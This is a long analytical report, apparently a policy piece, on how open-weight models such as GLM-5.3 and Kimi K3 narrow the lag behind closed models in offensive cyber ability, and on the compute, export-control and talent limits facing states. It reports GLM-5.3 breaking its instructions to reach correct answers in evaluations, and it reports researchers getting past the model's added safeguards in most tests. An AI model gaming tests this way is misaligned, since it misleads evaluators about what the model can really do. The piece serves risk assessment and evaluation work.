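A state doesn't have to train a model with a dangerous capability if it can download one. If an open-weight model can attack a computer network as well as a closed model could six months earlier, Russia or Iran needs only enough chips to run it. The developer can't see how they use the model or cut off their access. The strongest closed models are harder for such states to use. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting software flaws. If a state only wants to use a dangerous capability, tests of open-weight models are therefore a better guide to when it will be able to than the cost of training.

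### The British measurements

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which gives test results for two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

The models first tried 70 narrow cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could typically solve the easiest 18, while the hardest eight require more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

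The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4-Pro and not among the best models for cyber work even when it was new.

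The headline lag of 4 to 7 months therefore combines two results for GLM-5.2 and is not a margin of error. V4-Pro was further behind than that on the simulated network. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a particular hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan.

In internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. It has since shortened, but the gap in ability may not have. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks leading models can complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 the estimate was every 4.7 months. At the older rate, a lag of 6 to 10 months means that leading models can complete tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long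 as open-weight models can. At the newer rate, a lag of 4 to 7 months means 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. So open-weight models seem to be improving faster too, but not fast enough to narrow the gap in ability.

### Two other estimates of the lag

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, a lag of four months. In general ability, the model matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months.

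In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier, using a version of Epoch AI's capabilities index built for cyber tests. According to a summary of a separate study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, the older GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind.

All of these estimates fall between four and seven months, even though the testers used different tasks and ways of combining them. The two government institutes' estimates are the closest to each other, and both institutes tested the same open-weight model and matched it to the same closed one. Epoch AI's longer figure could mean that the lag has grown since June. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had ever seen, so the next open-weight model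 had to improve much more to stay four months behind. But Epoch AI tested a different model with different tests, so the difference could also come from the method.

The shorter figures may somewhat understate the gap. CAISI's two main cyber benchmarks are public, and *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. CAISI's software results show the same pattern. On a public test of fixing software bugs, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and Mythos Preview 90 percent. On a private test of translating programs between programming languages, they scored 42 and 80 percent. Z.ai had rated GLM-5.2 above Opus 4.7 at coding, but on the private test it scored well below even Opus 4.6.

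The choice of test can shift the estimated lag by several months. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI found DeepSeek's V4-Pro about eight months behind the US frontier in general ability. The lag on the British institute's narrow cyber tasks was five months.

### How much of the April jump is now downloadable

In July, the two government institutes tested Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot, shortly before Moonshot published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the model's results on The Last Ones. The table compares them with other models' results. The April figures for Mythos Preview come from *AI cyber capabilities cross the 32-step attack line*, and the May figure comes from Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos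 cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

| Model | Weights | Average step reached, of 32 | Complete attacks in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June) | open | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 (July) | open | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | closed | 22 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 (April) | closed | – | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version (May) | closed | – | 6 |

By July the most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average. Kimi K3 had made up part of the April jump on this test, but it was much further behind at turning known software flaws into working attacks. ExploitBench measures this skill with 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. UK AISI and CAISI measured scores of 32 percent for Kimi K3 and 24 percent for GLM-5.2, both well below those of the leading American models. Those leading models achieved the most serious result, running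 any code they chose, for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 did not achieve it for any. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that reliance on distillation might explain the shortfall.

If so, it didn't hold back Z.ai for long. In August the company announced GLM-5.3 with an ExploitBench score of 54.4 percent, as *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports. CAISI had measured 57.2 percent for Mythos Preview. The two scores aren't quite comparable. *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai's own description of the model, says the company pooled the milestones the model reached across three revisions of the test, which tends to raise the total.

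Anthropic's researchers broadly confirmed the advance in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete exploits without human help. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and favours restricting such models, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but it gains nothing commercially by admitting that a free model comes close to one of its own. The title of Abdullahi (2026), *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, seems a fair reading of the evidence.

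Epoch AI's researchers also tested GLM-5.3 on real software. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model produced working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. People could therefore download a model with Mythos-like ability in this kind of work about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

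Network attacks took somewhat longer. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and in December AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that it had performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, from June, on three new and harder simulated networks. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the details:

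- On a small company network with basic protections, including antivirus software on every machine, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two.
- On a harder version, in which the attacker starts outside the network, Kimi succeeded once in ten attempts. Mythos 5 never finished, although its average performance was comparable.
- On Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted route in, both failed in all twelve attempts.

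Mythos 5 was at the closed frontier in June, so open-weight models had probably matched the whole April jump in this kind of attack by November, seven months later. Faisal puts the lag behind Mythos 5 at about four and a half months, which would mean the lag has held steady since July. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind on a general index when its weights came out. Its cyber ability seems to lag further than its general ability.

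The leading closed models have meanwhile improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models succeeded on the hardest network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027.

### Biology

The evidence on biological weapons is much weaker. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results, and there is no comparable estimate of the lag in months for biology. The available tests measure scientific knowledge or willingness to answer, neither of which closely measures the ability to make a weapon.

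CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions and found that it answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models, though fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI scored only whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether its answers were correct, so a model that gave detailed but wrong instructions would score well even though it would be useless to a weapons programme.

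Tests of general scientific knowledge at least check for accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, which covers biology, chemistry and physics, CAISI measured 91.4 percent for GLM-5.2 and 92.9 percent for Mythos Preview, a difference smaller than the measurement error. On harder olympiad problems, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5 percent and the three closed models scored between 79 and 83 percent. These gaps are much narrower than in exploit development, where Mythos Preview scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2. But both tests mix biology with other sciences, and scores above 90 percent on GPQA Diamond leave little room for a better model to score much higher.

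AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that leading models outperform experts with doctorates on some chemistry and biology tasks. The report also estimates the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, so a downloadable model has probably reached a similar level since, though the chemistry and biology finding isn't specific to open-weight models.

Developers of some 2025 models couldn't rule out that those models would meaningfully help novices with biological weapons. GLM-5.2 matches a closed model from December 2025 in general ability. If its biological ability has kept pace, which nobody has shown, such help can't be ruled out for GLM-5.2 either, and anyone can run it without the original developer's safeguards.

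Help for novices is also the wrong measure for a state, because a government that wants biological weapons can hire trained biologists and give them a laboratory. The model matters if it helps those biologists solve problems that would otherwise stop them. Testing this would require trials in which skilled teams do laboratory work with and without the model. Without such trials, there is no good basis for estimating when biological capabilities will spread, and the fact that no one has measured the lag is no reason to think it is long.

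### From test networks to real operations

A successful attack on a test network doesn't show that a model could break into a defended one. The Last Ones was built with a route through it and has no defenders, and the model starts with access to the network and faces no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI therefore concluded from Kimi K3's one complete run only that the model can autonomously attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems. The December tests used better-protected networks, but Faisal notes that these still had no active defenders, response team or cloud services.

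The samples are also very small. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. The difference between Kimi K3.1 Pro's three successes and Mythos 5's two could therefore easily be chance, but the contrast with GPT-6 Astra on the hardest network is too large for chance to explain.

Cheating can make scores harder to interpret, because a correct answer that a model gets by breaking a test's rules is little evidence of whether it could do the task itself. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 could carry out attacks with several stages, but also that it broke its instructions in other evaluations.

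Other limits of the tests may make the danger look smaller than it is. AISI thinks its July results slightly understate what the open-weight models can do, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. A state could spend months on that. It would also have its own hackers, who could gain the initial access, take over where the model stalls and decide which targets matter. A model that fails to finish an attack alone could still save a skilled team weeks of work.

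*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that in late 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which the attackers had used Claude to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work. Anthropic could detect the campaign because Claude is a closed model and the attackers were using it through Anthropic's service. By June 2026 GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, could match Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on a simulated network attack. If a state ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, no AI company would be monitoring its use.

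The release of GLM-5.3 did not cause an immediate disaster. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, argued a few weeks before the end of October that the model had crossed the threshold set by Mythos, and that little had visibly changed more than a month after its weights came out. A wave of disclosures of critical software flaws followed, which some called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by the earlier view but is more nervous about it, and points out that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack.

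The disclosures don't show what open-weight models contributed, since defenders and users of closed models were also looking for flaws. A quiet month is also weak evidence about states, because intelligence services try to stay hidden for years, unlike criminals who have to make themselves known to demand a ransom.

### Whether developers will keep publishing weights

States that rely on downloadable models depend on developers' decisions to publish them. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks in August because of the model's hacking ability. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*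 (2026). Z.ai then released the model under the permissive MIT licence. Fasano and colleagues got past its added safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests.

Moonshot attached more conditions to Kimi K3, but they mainly concern companies that sell access to the model or build large products on it. They don't apply to internal use, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, and a foreign intelligence service would be unlikely to follow a licence anyway.

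Pressure for stricter limits on open-weight models is growing. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning about open-weight models with cyber skills close to the frontier. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes another critic, Papadatos, saying that the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities". Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, replies that the same models help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of new models reportedly doesn't yet cover open-weight ones.

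Companies have so far continued to publish model weights. Amazon released the weights of Ergo on 1 December, less than a month after Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka puts Ergo 175 days behind the closed frontier, and finds that the best American open-weight model trails the best Chinese one by about three months. If the Chinese companies stopped publishing, a state could use American models instead and would be delayed by roughly another three months, at least in general ability.

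If every developer stopped releasing downloadable models, mid-tier states would keep the ones they already had. Those models would be about as capable at network attacks as the best closed models of June 2026. The states could improve them with further training, but they would otherwise gain later capabilities only through theft, paid access or models they trained themselves.

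## Compute needed to run models at operational scale

A state that has downloaded a model still needs chips to run it. The developer trains the model once, but running it uses compute for every task, and thousands of copies working day and night need far more chips than a model answering questions in one ministry. Two states with the same model can therefore get very different amounts of work out of it.

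### How much a cluster can do

*GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*, a Russian open-weight model, has 36 billion active parameters. At two operations per active parameter, it needs about 7.2 × 10^10 operations per token. One attempt at a simulated network attack using the full 100 million tokens that AISI allowed would require about 7.2 × 10^18 operations. An H100 running at 30 percent of its peak speed would take about 6.7 hours to perform them. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could complete about 3,600 such attempts a day.

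The cluster also has to hold the model in memory. GigaChat 3.1 Ultra has 702 billion parameters, which take up 702 gigabytes at one byte each. A standard server with eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes of memory, so the model doesn't fit on one, and its developers' example setup uses two servers with 16 chips in total. At 16 chips per copy, a 1,000-chip cluster has room for 62 copies, each of which has to work on many tasks at once to reach the total of 3,600.

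Real throughput is usually lower, mainly because chips spend much of their time fetching numbers from memory. To write one token, they must read all 36 billion active parameters. At an H100's memory speed of about 3.35 terabytes a second, that takes 11 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes less than a tenth of a millisecond at peak speed. Operators reduce the waste by processing many tasks together, so that chips can read the parameters once to write the next token for every task. But each task also needs memory for its own text, which limits how many can share a chip. In a mixture-of-experts model, sharing saves less because different tasks use different parameters.

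Chips in separate servers also lose time exchanging results, and an agent may leave its share of the chips idle while it waits for a network scan. A single task can't run faster by using the whole cluster, because a model generates tokens one at a time.

Counting operations is a poor measure of how well a chip runs models. Epoch AI built an Inference Performance Index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* uses this index and finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Newer chips are evidently much better at this work than their arithmetic speed suggests. A state that can only get older chips is at a greater disadvantage in running models than in training them.

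### What a run costs

At advertised prices, AISI's 100-million-token attempts cost about $85 each with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. A thousand attempts would cost about $85,000 with either Claude model and about $1,200 with V4-Pro. AISI didn't run the open-weight models through their developers' own services, so it warns that actual costs may differ.

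V4-Pro is cheaper partly because it is less capable, but even on the tasks that it and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 on the tasks it shared with Opus 4.6, which cost $15.17. A state using V4-Pro could make about 45 attempts for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts are an advantage in hacking, where an attacker can easily tell whether an exploit works, but they don't help with tasks the model never solves.

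The $1.19 figure also suggests that the estimate of 3,600 attempts a day may be too low in one respect. At $2 per chip-hour, 6.7 hours on an H100 would cost about $13. DeepSeek may be selling below cost, but more likely most of the 100 million tokens were text the model had already processed. An agent rereads its earlier work at every step, and a provider that has stored the intermediate results can skip most of the arithmetic. A well-run cluster could therefore exceed 3,600 attempts a day on tasks of this kind, while one that mostly writes new text would fall well short.

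### Uses that need few runs and uses that need many

Finding one serious software vulnerability takes little compute. Epoch AI's researchers spent about $1,000 on each of GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits. At $2 per chip-hour, that would pay for about 500 hours on one H100, or less than three days on an eight-chip server. Linux.org.ru, a Russian technology site, reports that each exploit took 12 to 48 hours to develop.

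An attacker can then reuse the exploit against every computer that hasn't received the fix. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), the attacker could read any file on a victim's computer just by getting the victim to load a web page. One successful run could therefore be enough for an intelligence service. But more runs can't always make up for a model's limits. The researchers spent roughly $100,000 trying to do this to Chrome and failed, so a state with the same model would probably gain more from a better model than from more chips.

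Other uses need a steady supply of compute. The table gives three invented workloads for a model with 36 billion active parameters. The last two columns show how many H100s each workload needs at 30 percent and at 3 percent of peak speed. The lower speed is more realistic when a model generates a lot of text on a poorly organised cluster.

| Use | Assumed workload | Tokens a day | H100s at 30% | H100s at 3% |
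|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance | 2,000 tokens of messages a day from each of 80 million people | 1.6 × 10^11 | 440 | 4,400 |
| Sustained cyber campaign | 1,000 attacks a day, 100 million tokens each | 10^11 | 280 | 2,800 |
| Automated research | 100,000 agents, 100 million tokens a day each | 10^13 | 28,000 | 280,000 |

Surveillance of written messages alone takes little compute. The model mostly processes existing text, which it can do many tokens at a time, so the lower figure of 440 chips is more realistic. A small model with 3 billion active parameters could do the first pass on about 37 chips and send only suspicious messages to the larger model. Phone calls, photographs and video would add many more tokens, as would letting the model reason about each message before judging it. Even so, a shortage of chips probably wouldn't prevent a determined government from reading its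 citizens' messages automatically.

A cyber campaign of this size would also need at most a few thousand chips. If one attack in ten succeeded, as in the tests of Kimi K3 on an undefended network, the state would break into 100 networks a day. Real networks have defenders, so it would succeed less often. It would also need fresh internet addresses to attack from and people to use what it stole, and it could well run short of those before chips.

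Automated research is different because more agents can always try more ideas, and rivals are doing the same. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the chips the industry can make from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion using V4-Pro. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* speculatively estimates that the company could run about 7 million human-equivalent workers on tasks that AI can already do, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Even the bottom of that range is far more than a state could run on 1,000 chips. AI research also needs compute for experiments, which the table leaves out.

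### The case that inference compute keeps poorer states behind

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Oxford philosopher Toby Ord considered what happens if developers improve their models mainly by letting them use more compute on each task. Someone who downloads or steals the weights would then also need enough chips to run the model at its full ability. Ord concluded that rapid growth in compute per task would make open-weight models less important, along with protecting closed models' weights from theft. It would also reduce the impact of the first models to match human ability, because they would be so expensive to run that few copies could work at once.

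The effect may be modest. In a later version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) expected it only to "somewhat lower" the importance of open-weight models. The argument also depends on when the extra compute is used. If a developer uses it during training, for example to generate long solutions and teach the model to reach the same answers more directly, anyone who downloads the finished weights gets much of the benefit without paying for that compute. Reasoning models get some of their ability from extra compute in training and some from extra compute when they run, so Ord's argument applies to them only in part.

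*Agentic Inequality* (2025) distinguishes the quality of the agents people have from their quantity. It predicts that unequal access to agents will create new imbalances of power, because agents can act for their owners in large numbers and compete directly with other people's agents. Open-weight models reduce the difference in quality between a mid-tier state and the leading countries, but not the difference in quantity. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, leaving about 18 percent for all other countries.

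Competition for that compute is also growing. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put supply growth at three- to fourfold a year and demand growth at about tenfold, but noted that the two are hard to compare directly. If these figures are right, providers will have to raise prices or turn customers away, and they are unlikely to give a sanctioned state priority. A state that already owns its chips would avoid higher rental prices but would pay more for new chips.

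### The reply from falling prices

The cost of running a model of fixed ability is falling quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75 percent on GPQA Diamond at a cost of about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

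If costs fall 13-fold a year, a job that costs $1 million today would cost about $6,000 in two years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall of roughly five- to tenfold a year. According to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI gave the same range in a reply to Ord. Denain accepted that newer models use more inference compute but thought Ord had greatly underestimated how fast it was getting cheaper. Even at fivefold a year, the $1 million job would cost $40,000 after two years.

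However, a state running its own chips can't expect the full 13-fold saving. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability until competition brings the price down. Smaller profit margins don't reduce the compute a state needs to run a model. Some of the cheapest models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, are also closed, so a state can't download them.

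Better hardware accounts for another part. If the slower 4.7-fold rate includes a 1.49-fold yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar, smaller models, shorter answers and better software account for the remaining threefold or so. A state with 1,000 ageing H100s could then run 3,600 tasks of a given difficulty a day this year, about 11,000 next year and over 30,000 the year after. The gain from these methods could be smaller than threefold, since chips have improved more at running models than at plain arithmetic, but the state could still run more tasks each year without buying more chips.

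A state could also spread models small enough for one gaming graphics card across thousands of ordinary computers, which foreign governments would find much harder to track than a large data centre.

Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, points out that the leading companies' models are also getting cheaper to run at any given level of performance, and sees this as a reason to worry less about open-weight models. Defenders with more money can use the same savings to check more code and monitor more networks. If the leaders' inference capacity also grows 4.6-fold a year while a state's stock of chips stays the same, the ratio of the leaders' output to the state's grows 4.6-fold each year, even as the state's own output rises.

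So Ord's argument is strongest for activities where states compete on volume, such as automated research, and for capabilities so new that each use still takes a lot of compute. It is weak for finding a vulnerability or reading a population's messages, because these take a fixed amount of work, which falling compute requirements soon bring within reach.

### Renting chips abroad

A state without enough chips can try to rent them. At $2 per chip-hour, 1,000 H100s would cost $48,000 a day, or $17.5 million a year, which almost any government could afford. The difficulty is finding a provider that will accept the state as a customer.

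The United States tightened its rules on such rentals in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which is responsible for export controls, wanted to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip shipments (BIS, 2026). The main target is China. *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* (Haslam, 2026) describes the rule as a measure against Chinese companies, and *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) discusses it as a restriction on China.

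Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires exporters to get a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that supplies "significant" compute to companies based in Macau or in any country under a US arms embargo, including Russia and Iran. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based there, and chips that a data centre later switches to serving such customers. Data centres that already supply significant compute to these companies have 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions on future exports.

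"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* gives about 15,800 for an H100, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. That is a small number for training a frontier model but a large one for many of the uses a mid-tier state might want. By the earlier arithmetic, 760 H100s could complete about 2,700 attempts a day at 100 million tokens each, enough for the cyber campaign in the table if the chips ran reasonably efficiently.

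A Russian or Iranian customer may be limited to far fewer than 760 chips from one provider. The threshold appears to apply to everything a data centre supplies to companies from the listed countries, so a data centre with many Chinese customers may already be close to it. Data centres are also counted together if their operator links them to share work. But a customer could rent smaller amounts from several unrelated providers, or rent through a front company whose real owner the provider doesn't recognise.

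Other controls apply more directly to Russia and Iran. Under a January 2026 rule, BIS requires some exporters applying for a chip licence to list remote users in Russia, Iran and six other places, and the buyers must screen out unauthorised remote access. Ordinary sanctions also make many providers unwilling to deal with either country. China could offer them computing power on its own chips, which Washington would find harder to control, but it has little to spare. Epoch AI estimates that the Huawei data centre at Horinger, one of China's largest, has only 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

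Rented chips are also a poor choice for secret work. The owner can notice unusual activity, hand records to another government or cut off access during an operation. A state might accept those risks to process ordinary documents or test a new model, but an intelligence service would probably rather run its cyberattacks on a smaller cluster of its own.

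## Talent, data and engineering knowledge as limits

A state with its own cluster still has to work out how to train a model on it. Developers try many designs, datasets and settings before the final training run, and these trials usually cost far more than the run itself. They also need good training data, software that keeps thousands of chips working together, and people who have trained models before. Published figures for training compute generally count only the final run, so they make training from scratch look easier than it is.

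### What the final run leaves out

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) spent on compute for research and development with the cost of the final training runs for their released models. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese developers, had to publish their spending before they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. OpenAI's spending and the cost of the final runs at all three companies are estimates.

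| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

In total, the companies spent 4 to 10 times as much on R&D compute as on the final runs alone. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that they never released. The multiple is probably somewhat lower when measured in operations rather than dollars, because chips sit idle more often during experiments. At the same ratios, DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million run would imply total R&D compute spending of $25 million to $58 million.

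If a state divided its compute in the same way, the final run would get only 5 to 12 weeks of the cluster's time each year. Training GPT-4 within a year would then take roughly 7,500 to 18,000 H100s rather than 1,700. If the compute requirement fell two- to threefold a year, a state with only 1,700 could instead wait between 1.4 and 3.4 years for it to fall far enough.

A follower should need fewer experiments than a leader, since it can read papers, study rivals' models, or simply know that an approach works. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern and found that MiniMax devoted a larger share to final runs than OpenAI did, but Z.ai's share was not clearly different. Three companies are too few to settle the question, and both Chinese companies were trying to stay close to the frontier. A state content to reproduce a two-year-old model could probably skip more experiments than they did.

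### People and software

Of the two Chinese companies, MiniMax had fewer than 400 employees and Z.ai fewer than 1,000, according to Dolphin Research, and about three quarters of them worked in research and development. By Epoch AI's breakdown of their 2025 accounts, MiniMax spent about three times as much on research compute as on staff, and Z.ai 2.5 times as much. A mid-tier state could afford that many salaries but would have more trouble finding a few hundred people who know how to do the work.

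Much of the engineering knowledge needed for training concerns keeping a cluster running. Suppose a chip fails on average once every five years. In a cluster of 2,048 chips, the number DeepSeek used for V3, one would fail about every 21 hours, and a 57-day run would stop about 64 times. The software has to save the model's state regularly, find the faulty chip and resume without it, or the run will never finish. It also has to divide the model and the data so that chips rarely wait for one another. Denain and Wu assume that pretraining reaches 15 to 35 percent of the chips' peak speed. A team at the bottom of that range needs more than twice as many chip-hours for the same run as one at the top.

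Reinforcement learning requires a different kind of engineering from pretraining. Developers have to build a great many environments, which are tasks with a way to check the result, such as a broken program and the tests that a repaired version must pass. The environments must be varied enough to teach a general skill and hard to pass by cheating. Chips also run further below their peak speed than in pretraining, because they spend much of their time generating attempts.

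### Three ways to make up for less compute

In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho asks whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Developers with less compute could invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each of these narrows the gap only if it helps them more than it helps the leaders.

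Ho expects poorer developers to invent more slowly than the leaders, if anything, even though scarcity pushes them to invent. DeepSeek developed a more compact attention mechanism and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute, and a company with small training runs loses less when a risky idea fails. But testing ideas takes compute, and some methods, like the Transformer, save more compute in larger runs. The leaders can also outbid others for researchers. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google.

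Compute may not be the main reason for that record, since many of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed little hardware. This suggests that talent mattered more, which is no more encouraging for a state that is losing its specialists.

Copying has worked quickly at least twice. A small team of academics built RoseTTAFold, a protein-structure predictor, within seven months after AlphaFold 2 appeared, knowing only the outline of its design. RoseTTAFold scored 80 percent on one measure of accuracy, compared with 90 percent for AlphaFold 2. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies had their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and guesses that o1 took ten times as much.

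Ho still doubts that copying can offset a tenfold gap in compute. Even a developer that learned a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader would keep advancing in that time. The leaders also read the followers' papers. Economists have measured such spillovers in other industries. In one paper, a firm's market value rose by 2 to 3 percent when firms working on similar technology raised their research spending by 10 percent. A benefit of that size would hardly make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute.

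Distillation helps the poorer side most, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Ho's evidence for the size of the effect is patchy. The open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training method, so sixfold is an upper bound on distillation's contribution. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini plausibly has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 only about 56 percent of the time. Reductions in tokens and parameters don't correspond exactly to reductions in training compute, and Ho estimates that distillation reduces training compute several-fold.

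Ho concludes that the three methods together narrow a tenfold gap without closing it, though a large breakthrough could change this. Ho thinks Chinese companies are unlikely to get much closer to the American ones over the next two or three years. Tang Jie of Zhipu has suggested that the gap may be widening.

However, a method has to help the poorer side more only if the two sides are racing. Ho's scepticism about copying gives good reason to doubt that Russia could compete at the frontier, but much less reason to doubt that it could match a model the leaders have already surpassed.

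### What a small model can learn from a large one

Developers now use "distillation" for two methods. In the original one, a student model learns from the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible next token. In the other, the student trains only on the teacher's finished text, which carries less information per token but is usually all that a customer of a closed model sees.

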